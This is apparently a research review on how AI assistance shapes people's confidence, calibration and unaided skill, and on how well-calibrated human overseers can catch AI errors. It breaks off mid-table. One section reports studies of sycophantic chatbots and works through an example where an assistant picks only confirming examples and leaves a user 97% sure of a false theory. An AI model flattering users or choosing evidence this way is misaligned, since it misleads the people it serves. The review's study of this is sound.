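The act of choosing whether to take advice may also affect self-confidence. In the first experiment, self-confidence rose most among people who declined advice, but people who never had the option showed no such rise. Those who declined may have learned that they could manage alone, or they may have wanted to justify their decision.

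Random assignment shows the average effect of advice, which the first experiment couldn't. But it may understate the effect in ordinary use. When the researchers assigned the advice, only 25% of the plans were close to it, about half the rate among people who had asked for it. Outside the laboratory, the people who get the most AI advice will often be those who trust themselves least and check the advice least.

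### Which part of the work the AI does

An AI can remember the facts of a case for someone, judge what those facts mean, or do both. Psychologists call handing mental work to an outside aid cognitive offloading. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) varied how much help people got with memory and judgment while solving diagnostic problems. People who worked without help were the best calibrated. Those who handed over only the judgment were overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgment were underconfident.

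One possible reason is that people who still have to remember the facts feel involved in the decision. When the AI's conclusion fits those facts, they may feel that they reached it themselves. Someone who hands everything over to the AI doesn't have that feeling and has little to base her confidence on. A more mundane explanation is the hard-easy effect. If people answered most accurately when they had the most help, they may have looked underconfident only because the task had become easier.

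The result does rule out the idea that more help always means more overconfidence. Ballotti's dissertation supports the same conclusion. Students watched a statistics lecture and then practiced with constant, delayed, or no access to an AI, as randomly assigned. Ballotti then asked them directly to predict their scores on a test without AI or other help, which they took afterward.

Students with constant access predicted lower scores than students without AI, while those with delayed access did not. Ballotti found no sign of the overconfidence that earlier research on outside help had reported. Practicing with AI also harmed test performance, so the lower predictions may have been sensible. (The abstract also mentions a small positive effect of AI practice on learning, which is hard to reconcile with this.)

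These students may have avoided the usual mistake because the help was obvious. Someone who finishes a problem after glancing at a hint can easily believe she solved it herself, but a student who has watched a chatbot solve one problem after another knows where the solutions came from and may worry about losing access to it. This explanation would also fit the underconfidence that *Beyond Access* found among statistics students with unrestricted use of a language model.

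### Longer answers

The way an assistant writes can also affect how sure people are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from language models with explanations that varied in length and in how much certainty they expressed, using phrases such as "I am not sure" and "I am somewhat sure".

Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers, but no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

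People also trusted an answer less when the explanation expressed doubt. Such wording could help them tell right answers from wrong ones if the assistant expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong. Length is a worse signal because a model can write a long explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

Steyvers and colleagues measured people's confidence in the AI, not in themselves. Koch (2026) suggests in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that a fluent explanation can make readers think they understand the subject better than they do. This is plausible because people can't easily tell whether they have understood an explanation or only found it easy to read. Testing it would require asking readers to predict how well they could answer similar questions alone.

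The content of an explanation can matter more than its length. Koch cites research by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved people's metacognition by showing them how their reasoning differed from the model's.

Users may not choose the style of advice that helps them most. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true, with optional advice in eight styles. Accuracy improved most when the advice gave the key facts directly or walked people through the reasoning, but people's favorite style redirected them to plausible but tangential context. Each style covered a different set of only five claims, so some of the differences between styles may come from the claims.

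### Agreement

A user can also become more certain because the assistant agrees with her. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain that it can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from what she sees. In their analysis, a sycophantic AI selects examples that fit the user's theory instead of drawing them from the world as it is.

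Suppose a user is trying to work out which numbers from 1 to 20 belong to a set. She thinks the set is equally likely to be the even numbers or all twenty, and it is actually all twenty. A neutral assistant picks examples from the set at random, so each one has a 50% chance of being odd and showing her that the set isn't just the even numbers. After five examples, the chance that she hasn't learned the truth is only 1 in 32.

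A sycophantic assistant that knows she favors the theory that the set contains only even numbers shows her only even numbers. If she thinks it is picking at random from the set, each example doubles the odds in favor of her theory, because a given even number is twice as likely to be picked from a set of ten as from a set of twenty. After five examples, the odds are 32 to 1 and she is 97% sure of a theory that is false. The examples were all true and her logic was sound, but she was wrong about how the assistant chose them. If she had known, she would have learned nothing from the examples and stayed at 50%.

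Flattery from an AI can make people surer of themselves. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal disputes, with 2,405 participants. Some read about an imaginary dispute and an AI's response to it. Others discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat, according to the 2025 preprint of the same title. A single interaction with a flattering AI made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

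The flattering AI was compared with one that didn't flatter. In the experiment with imaginary disputes, the second AI was instructed to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. The flattery may have made people surer, the criticism may have made them less sure, or both may have happened. Separating these effects requires a group that uses no AI.

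Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). Participants stated their views and how certain they were before being randomly assigned to conditions (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. The chatbots also made people more likely to think they were better than average (PsyPost, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*). These results don't measure calibration, because views on gun control can't be checked against an answer key, and people can overrate themselves compared with others while judging their own answers correctly.

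### A test with ordinary chatbots

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, while models deliberately made more or less sycophantic sometimes changed them. Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment compared an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one and no chatbot.

Each of 1,510 people made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest, how much to give to a stranger, or what someone's tax bill would be. They first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with one of the study's chatbots for up to four minutes or went straight to their decision.

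The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised, on average, favored the user's initial leaning. Yet users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who hadn't chatted. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected these users to move further apart. The more sycophantic bot, whose considerations favored the user's leaning 77% of the time, removed the convergence but did not push people further apart than having no chat.

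Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery and allow for it, as the user in the number example could have done. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less. In the logic experiments, by contrast, AI literacy was linked to overestimation. Both findings can hold because people can know how often a chatbot agrees with them without knowing how often it is right.

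The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident in their decisions. On problems with a right answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified. Conlon and Schwardmann don't report whether confidence rose by more than accuracy. People also became more confident on questions of taste and morality, where answers can't be checked. The chatbot did not push people further apart on these questions, but Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery could do more to confirm people's views when their identity is at stake.

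### Has AI separated results from self-knowledge?

Koch combines much of this evidence in a single account. He argues that AI opens a gap between four things that usually go together: the quality of what people produce, what they understand, how well calibrated they are, and how able they think they are. His model has three parts:

- The quality of people's output rises much more than their understanding.
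- Their opinion of themselves rises about as much as their output.
- Their calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

Good evidence supports the first part. In the advice experiments, people who copied ChatGPT's plan produced more complete work but usually didn't notice that a step was missing. Ballotti's students practiced with an AI and did worse when they worked without it.

The second part is true of people's estimates of what they achieved with the AI. In Fernandes and colleagues' second experiment, people's guesses rose by almost exactly as much as their scores. Estimates should rise this way when the question is about the joint result. The rise would be a mistake only if people's estimates of their unaided ability rose too, and so far they mostly haven't. Participants in the logic experiment gave the same estimate before and after using ChatGPT, advice on two events didn't raise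 people's self-confidence on a later one, and Ballotti's students lowered their predictions.

The third part has the least support. Koch says the logic experiments show that the gap between performance and self-assessment widens with AI. That matches the comparison with the outside sample in the first experiment, but in the second experiment the gap was almost the same with AI (3.8 points) as without it (3.9). Cheatle and Banks found worse calibration among people with help, but this included both overconfidence and underconfidence. Koch's model allows for both, since he expects different results depending on whether people base their confidence on the AI's fluency or on independent evidence of their skill. This makes the model more realistic but also harder to prove wrong. Koch calls his paper a conceptual synthesis and says researchers still need to test the idea in areas such as coding,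 writing and medicine.

If people take credit for an AI's work, then the more they use it, the more they should overestimate how well they would score without it. A direct test would measure people's scores with and without AI and ask them to estimate both. Fernandes and colleagues asked for both estimates but measured only the score with AI, while Ballotti asked students to predict their score without it.

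## What happens to self-monitoring with long use

Experiments on AI and self-assessment seldom last more than an hour or two, but many people now use an assistant every working day. The argument that long use erodes calibration starts from the idea that people stay calibrated by checking their own judgments against outcomes. A weather forecaster estimates the chance of rain and finds out the next day whether it rained. If an assistant gives its forecast first and she adopts it, she has made no judgment of her own to check. She still sees whether it rained, but she can learn only how accurate the assistant is.

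*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people who never work without AI don't learn what they can do on their own. Koch adds that heavy users may become less skilled while losing the signal that would show them how much skill they have lost. Their accuracy would then fall while their confidence stayed the same.

Lost practice could slow this learning a great deal. Someone who says 80% when she should say 65% needs 150 to 200 answers, across all her confidence levels, to discover that she is overconfident. If she answers 20 questions a week and learns the results, that takes about two months. If an assistant answers nine in ten of those questions before she does, it takes between one and a half and two years.

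Suppose her unaided accuracy meanwhile falls from 80% to 70%. If she remains 80% confident, she becomes overconfident by 10 points. If her confidence adjusts as weakly as it did among Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained participants on harder questions, it falls to about 76%, and she is overconfident by 6 points.

The argument assumes that ordinary work keeps people calibrated, but this is often doubtful. Most people learn little about how well calibrated they are from seeing outcomes, and forecasters with three years in the geopolitical tournament were no better calibrated than those with one. People whose work never taught them calibration have less calibration to lose. The argument is strongest for jobs like weather forecasting, where people state probabilities and soon see the results. It also applies only to assistants that answer before the user does, because a user who answers first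 still makes a judgment that can be scored.

### Practicing mathematics with a chatbot

The best-known evidence that using AI can harm people's ability to work without it comes from a high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment there with nearly 1,000 students in grades nine to eleven. The experiment's four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

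In each session, students solved practice problems on material they had already covered in class. One group had only notes and textbooks. Another also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Students scored 48% higher in practice with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When they then worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot. (The 17% is relative, so a student who would otherwise have scored 60 scored about 50.) GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this drop.

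*Designing Against Deskilling* reports that the students who had practiced with GPT Base did not recognize that their performance had suffered. If they expected the grade they would have earned without AI, they overestimated themselves by the full size of the loss. The loss would have been hard for them to notice, because their scores were low compared with those of other students, and no student could see how she would have done if she had practiced from the textbook.

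This result partly supports the argument, because the students' skill suffered and they didn't realize it. However, they used the chatbot only during the practice part of four sessions, on material they were still learning. The experiment therefore shows that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, but not that it can weaken one they already have.

### Fractions, reading and code

Liu and colleagues found a similar loss after only 10 to 15 minutes. In three experiments, they gave some people an assistant based on GPT-5 for a series of problems, then removed it without warning. Everyone did three more problems unaided and could skip any of them.

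| | Solved after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants could pass this test by copying the assistant's answers. In the second experiment, they used an unaided test to screen people beforehand, and the gap fell from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

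The increase in skipping doesn't fit neatly with the idea that people's confidence stays the same. They may have skipped more because they felt less able, which would mean their confidence fell along with their performance. Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, that getting instant answers makes unaided work feel slow and tiring. They didn't ask people how confident they were, so the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

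Programmers lose some practice when an assistant writes their code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers completed two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an assistant that was able to write all the code. On a quiz afterward, without AI, this half scored about 4 points lower out of 27 than the other half, which the paper describes as a 17% difference.

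The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the mistakes that developers without AI made and fixed during the tasks. Such mistakes also give practice in self-assessment. When a programmer expects her code to work and gets an error message, she learns at once that she was too confident. She gets no such correction when an assistant writes code that runs the first time.

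*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had ChatGPT with 26 who did not. The students with ChatGPT scored higher on the coding tasks (89% versus 69%) but did worse on two later quizzes about the material. Immediately after the session, 48% of them could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the students without AI. People who can't remember their own work have little evidence for judging how well they understood it.

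Some experiments have found no loss, or a gain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a supervised trial in which Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 people an assistant. Access raised their unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial in which 187 dental students trained for a week from videos, with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on an unaided skills test. In the LMU Munich experiment on fractions, access to an assistant made no clear difference.

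How people use the assistant may explain much of the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, people who asked for explanations made most of the gains, while people who had the assistant write text lost theirs once they had to work alone. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well before they had the AI. But people chose how to use it, and the ones who asked for answers may have been less interested in learning.

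### Doctors who had become used to AI

None of these experiments shows what happens to experts over months. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which software can mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors in Poland who regularly used such software performed when it was switched off (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

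In the three months before the AI software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterward, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 procedures (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). According to Scientific American, Budzyń and colleagues think constant use of AI may make doctors less motivated and focused.

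A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall, because other things may have changed too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists several published criticisms. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

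A Norwegian study found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
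| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's odds of finding a growth differed significantly between the first and last phases. The experienced doctors' odds in the last phase were 0.93 times their odds in the first, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The equivalent figure for the Polish decline is about 0.73, just below that range, so a loss that large seems unlikely among the experienced Norwegians, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

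The result for less experienced doctors is weaker. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. By then the group had also gained more than a year of practice, which could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Perhaps doctors who expect help pay less attention, and recover once they know they will be working alone. This would suggest that they haven't lost their skill, but it wouldn't show whether they know when their attention has slipped.

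Neither study reports how confident the doctors were. Doctors could also get worse at colonoscopy without realizing it, with or without AI, because they see the growths they find but rarely learn about those they miss. Software could provide this feedback if it let them finish looking at a stretch of bowel before marking what they had overlooked. In the Norwegian study, the software was active throughout the inspection, so the doctors had no completed judgment of their own to compare with its marks.

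### Whether people notice

People would stay calibrated if they knew how much skill they had lost. Some evidence suggests that they have at least a rough idea. In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers who worked without AI reported learning more than those who had it, and they had in fact learned more. In Ballotti's study, students with constant access to an AI expected to do worse on an unaided test.

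But both groups of developers found the quiz about equally difficult, although the group that had used AI did considerably worse. People may recognize that they have learned less without noticing the difference when they answer a particular question. These results are exploratory and come from a small sample, so they can't settle the matter.

People who use AI will have trouble judging their own skill from their recent results, because those results include the AI's work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people's performance with AI systematically overstated how well they later did without it. When working alone afterward, those who had requested help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People chose whether to ask for help, so some of this difference may have existed from the start.

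### Trust and checking

A worker who checks an AI's output still makes judgments and sometimes finds out she was wrong. Long use would do more damage to self-monitoring if people gradually stopped checking. In 2025, Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. As Koch summarizes the results, people who trusted the AI more put less effort into critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities did more to evaluate and steer its output.

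This survey can't show that trust makes people careless. People who dislike checking may prefer to trust the AI, or people may trust it most on easy tasks that need little thought. Checking less is also sensible when the AI is reliable. And because the workers were describing their own thinking, any who had stopped noticing the AI's errors couldn't report how many they missed.

The finding about self-confidence is just as hard to interpret. The confident workers may have been experts who knew what to look for, or they may have overrated both their abilities and the care they took. We would need to know how often they were right to tell which. A single survey also can't show whether anyone's habits changed after they began using AI.

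An experiment by Fan and colleagues avoided some of these problems by tracing what people did instead of asking them. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, those of the 117 participants who had ChatGPT wrote better essays but monitored their own work less. Fan and colleagues call this "metacognitive laziness", but they found no detectable difference in how much people learned. People who monitor their work less often also don't necessarily judge it less accurately.

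### Calculators, search engines and satellite navigation

People have made similar predictions about earlier technologies, and many of them turned out to be wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite a well-known finding that people remember less when they expect to be able to look something up, parts of which have repeatedly failed to replicate. An analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults linked the use of technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. (People with healthier minds may simply use more technology.)

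Some of the worries were better supported. Habitual users of satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory, and it declined more steeply over three years. Cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation and diagnose failures. The pilots' case is closer to self-monitoring, since both involve noticing that something has gone wrong.

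*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical papers that investigated harm. Only 21 were about AI, and most of those relied on self-reports. The review deliberately left out benefits, so it can't show whether technology does more harm than good. However, it cites broader research that describes fears of "digital dementia" as vastly overstated.

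Generative AI could still break the pattern. Margondai and colleagues note that earlier tools stored information or did calculations, while AI can also compose and reason. A student with a calculator usually still has to decide what to calculate, and can get that wrong, but a student who pastes the whole problem into a chatbot skips that decision. Margondai and colleagues regard this difference as a hypothesis with only early support.

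### An assistant that weighs today against later

GPT Tutor shows that designers can protect learning, but doing so often makes results worse in the short term. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models this tradeoff mathematically. In the model, an algorithm selects which tests a doctor should run on each patient, and the doctor predicts the patient's risk from the results. The algorithm has accurate estimates of how much each result matters, but the doctor has mistaken beliefs that improve only for the tests she uses.

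In their example, the true weights of three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. If the tests are independent and on the same scale, her average squared error is:

error = sum of (true weight − believed weight)² for tests she runs + sum of (true weight)² for tests she skips

The first test is the most informative, but the doctor overestimates its importance so much that running it makes her predictions worse. For a single patient, the algorithm does best by recommending only the second and third tests. Now suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once.

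| | Error on first patient | Error on each later patient | Total for three patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second and third tests only | 0.0925 | 0.09 | 0.2725 |
| All three tests | 0.2525 | 0 | 0.2525 |

With one or two patients, it's better to work around the doctor's mistake. From the third patient on, it's better to let her make the mistake and learn from it. The answer also depends on how much the algorithm's designers care about the future. If each patient counts δ times as much as the one before, and the series goes on indefinitely, teaching her is better when:

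0.0925 + 0.09δ/(1 − δ) > 0.2525

This holds when δ is above 0.64. Noti and colleagues prove more generally that more patient algorithms choose more informative tests and so teach the user more. Algorithms also choose more informative tests when the user learns faster.

The model represents a doctor's knowledge of tests but not her confidence. It also assumes that she always makes the final prediction and eventually learns the truth about any test she keeps using, which is optimistic given how little people learn from single outcomes. But the same trade-off arises when an assistant asks for the user's answer before giving its own. The user loses some time today but gets a judgment she can check later. In the model's terms, a company that measures its assistant only by how quickly users finish their tasks has set δ close to zero.

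### The measurement nobody has made here

None of these studies measured calibration after months of AI use. The Turkish experiment lasted four sessions, the colonoscopy studies recorded what doctors found but not how sure they were, and Lee and colleagues had no record of whether people were right. Liu and colleagues call for experiments that follow people over many sessions, because they tested their own participants only immediately after removing the AI.

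A suitable experiment would compare people who use AI with people who go without it, measuring their unaided calibration and discrimination at the start and again after several months. The hardest part may be finding people who will go without AI for that long. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% did. An experiment could avoid this problem by letting everyone keep their assistant. For a random half of the participants, the assistant would respond only after the user had entered their own answer and confidence, and would later show whether that answer was right. If lost practice erodes calibration, these people should stay better calibrated than the others, even though both groups use AI equally often.

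## What user calibration can do for the oversight of AI

Suppose an AI and its human overseer answer the same 100 two-option questions. The AI gets 90 right and the overseer gets 70. If she is equally confident in all her answers, perfect calibration means saying 70% every time. The AI's answer is then always more likely to be right than hers, so she should never overrule it. Calibration training would still help an overseer who had been 95% confident and often overruled the AI, but it could only bring the number of correct final answers back up to 90.

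To add anything, she has to know which questions to answer herself. If she follows her own judgment on 20 questions and accepts the AI's answers to the other 80, the result depends on which 20 she picks.

| Questions she picks | She gets right | AI gets right | Total right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones the AI finds hard | 19 | 15 | 94 |
| Easy ones | 19 | 20 | 89 |
| Ones she is wrongly sure about | 14 | 18 | 86 |

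In the first two rows, her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones equally well, because in both she gets 19 of her chosen 20 right and 51 of the other 80. But on the easy questions the AI is even more accurate than she is, so overruling it lowers the total. An overseer's discrimination helps only if she can use it to find cases where the AI is wrong and she is right. If she can't find any, deferring to the AI is the correct decision.

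*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) presents a mathematical model of AI that is reliable on some tasks and not on others. The model implies that knowing where an AI is unreliable becomes less useful as its overall reliability rises. If the AI got 98 of the 100 questions right, even a perfect overseer could correct only two answers.

That calculation counts all mistakes equally, but overseers often have to guard against rare, serious ones. Suppose she approves or blocks an AI's actions, and letting a harmful one through is 20 times as bad as blocking a safe one. She should block any action with more than a 1 in 21 (about 5%) chance of being harmful. Her general level of confidence matters more here, because if she says 2% when she should say 8%, she will approve actions she ought to block. She also still needs discrimination, because if all she knows is that one action in ten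 is harmful, she has to block every action.

### Who gains from an AI's help

Ma et al. and Li et al. both linked poor calibration to poor use of an AI's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied people's estimates of their total score instead of their confidence in single answers. In the study, 249 people answered two sets of six logic questions. On each question, they chose an answer, saw advice from an AI that was right on four of the six, and could then change their answer. After each set, they estimated how many of their final answers were right.

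The table sorts people by how well they estimated their score on the first set.

| | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they had disagreed | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overrate themselves rely too little on AI. Their data fit this conclusion, but the causation could run the other way, because ignoring good advice lowers the score that a person's self-estimate is compared with. Suppose two people both guess that they got four answers right. One took the AI's good advice and got five, so she counts as underestimating herself. The other ignored it and got three, so he counts as overestimating himself.

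Between the two sets, about half the participants took a four-question tutorial that gave the right answers and explained why their own choices were wrong. Among the 87 who had misjudged their first score, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves, and the rise from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves could be chance.

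He and colleagues suspect that the tutorial made the first group feel superior to the AI. Luck is a simpler explanation. People who do better than they expected have often been lucky, and their next score tends to be lower. The average error was also likely to fall without any training, because the comparison leaves out everyone who had estimated correctly. On the second set, people who had taken the tutorial did not differ significantly from those who hadn't, which also suggests that the tutorial had little effect.

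*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) avoided these problems by measuring people's calibration on one set of questions and the AI's effect on another. The researchers showed 732 people 160 photographs and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. A randomly chosen 493 of the participants saw a well-calibrated AI's prediction for half the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of the people working alone.

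The AI's help raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more. People with low ability who were well calibrated gained the most, nearly 10 points. Less confident people did relatively badly when the AI was wrong, as did more confident people when it was right.

Caplin and colleagues define calibration as the gap between a person's average confidence and their accuracy, so Baruch, whose errors canceled out, would be perfectly calibrated. Their result therefore concerns people's general level of confidence, and suggests that it matters even if they get no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But 68% of the people who had the AI would have done better by copying all its answers, so much of the benefit of good calibration may have come from knowing when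 to defer to the AI.

They also estimated what would happen if everyone were perfectly calibrated. The gap in accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 5.8 points without AI and 3.9 with it. Perfect calibration would shrink it to 2.3, because the people who had the most to gain from the AI were also among the worst calibrated. The estimate assumes that training people to be well calibrated would have the same effect as their being well calibrated to begin with, which the experiment didn't test.

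The same pattern appears among professionals, but less clearly. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), Martin, who also worked on the photograph experiment, analyzed data from 227 radiologists who had examined chest X-rays with and without AI. Their accuracy, measured by agreement with a panel of five experts, was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better improved by about half a percentage point more with AI. This link was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured calibration by expected calibration error instead of the average gap.

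### Trust in the AI as a second kind of calibration

An overseer's trust in the AI can be well or badly calibrated, just as her confidence in herself can. If she expects the AI to be right 90% of the time and it is right 75% of the time, she trusts it too much. She also needs discrimination, meaning the ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

An AI can supply some of this discrimination through its stated confidence. Li and Steyvers worked out how much an ideal user could gain from it. Let c be the user's chance of being right, which in the simplest version is the same on every question, and let θ be the AI's accuracy. Let d be the distance between the AI's average confidence in its right and wrong answers, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. Then:

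combined accuracy = c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)]

r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2

Here logit x is the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x). The first part of the formula covers questions where the AI is so unsure that the user should answer for herself. The second covers questions where she follows the AI and it is right.

For the overseer who is right 70% of the time on everything, the formula gives a total of 90.5 out of 100 if the AI's confidence has an AUC of 0.76, 92.4 if the AUC is 0.89, and 95.7 if it is 0.99. So even an overseer who can't tell which of her own answers are wrong can usefully overrule an AI that tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The calculation assumes that she is still right 70% of the time when the AI is unsure, but questions that are hard for the AI may also be hard for her.

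Li and Steyvers also tested the idea on 110 people, who judged which of four colors appeared most often in a moving pattern of dots. Each person worked with one of five AIs. They answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could revise their answer before learning the correct one.

| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination (AUC) | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
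|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People who used the least accurate AI did better than the groups that used three of the more accurate ones, because that AI showed them when to ignore it.

An organization can also use the AI's confidence to decide which cases people review. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 AI-written sentences, which raters judged accurate or inaccurate. A fact-checking AI was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority verdict of several human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

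The raters didn't need to know anything about their own abilities for this to work. But they saw only the sentences the AI was unsure about. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, and that about 125 of them were in sentences it was more confident about, where no rater could correct them. An overseer who can recognize confident mistakes could therefore catch errors that this system can't.

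### Showing people better numbers

Displaying an AI's confidence helps only if people use it well. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI's advice. Well-calibrated confidence scores improved their accuracy by 20%, compared with 2% for miscalibrated ones. People tended to accept wrong advice that came with high confidence and reject right advice that came with low confidence. This suggests that the miscalibrated scores were also poor at separating right advice from wrong, so calibration may not fully explain the difference.

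*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) found that calibrating a model was not enough to bring people's decisions closer to its predictions. In one of the paper's two experiments, 150 people saw rain forecasts and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibration reduced the model's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but people's decisions changed significantly only when the researchers also exaggerated the calibrated probabilities.

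The exaggeration is based on prospect theory, which holds that people making risky choices treat probabilities as less extreme than they are. With the setting Nizri and colleagues used for Americans, a stated 90% has the effect of about 79%, and a stated 10% has the effect of about 17%. The correction made people follow the forecasts more closely, but an overseer who follows an AI more closely also follows its mistakes.

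People's stated trust in the model was about the same whichever probabilities they saw. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a similar gap between belief and behavior. Telling people how accurate an AI was made their beliefs about it more accurate but hardly changed how they used its recommendations. To find out whether overseers trust an AI appropriately, an organization needs to look at their decisions as well as ask them.

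### Learning what an AI's confidence means

People can learn to correct for an AI's distorted confidence if they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust*, 200 people watched moving dots for a second, then saw which color an AI thought was more common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The two colors had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by working out what the AI's confidence meant.

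| AI's stated confidence | Right judgments, first 10 trials | Right judgments, last 10 of 50 |
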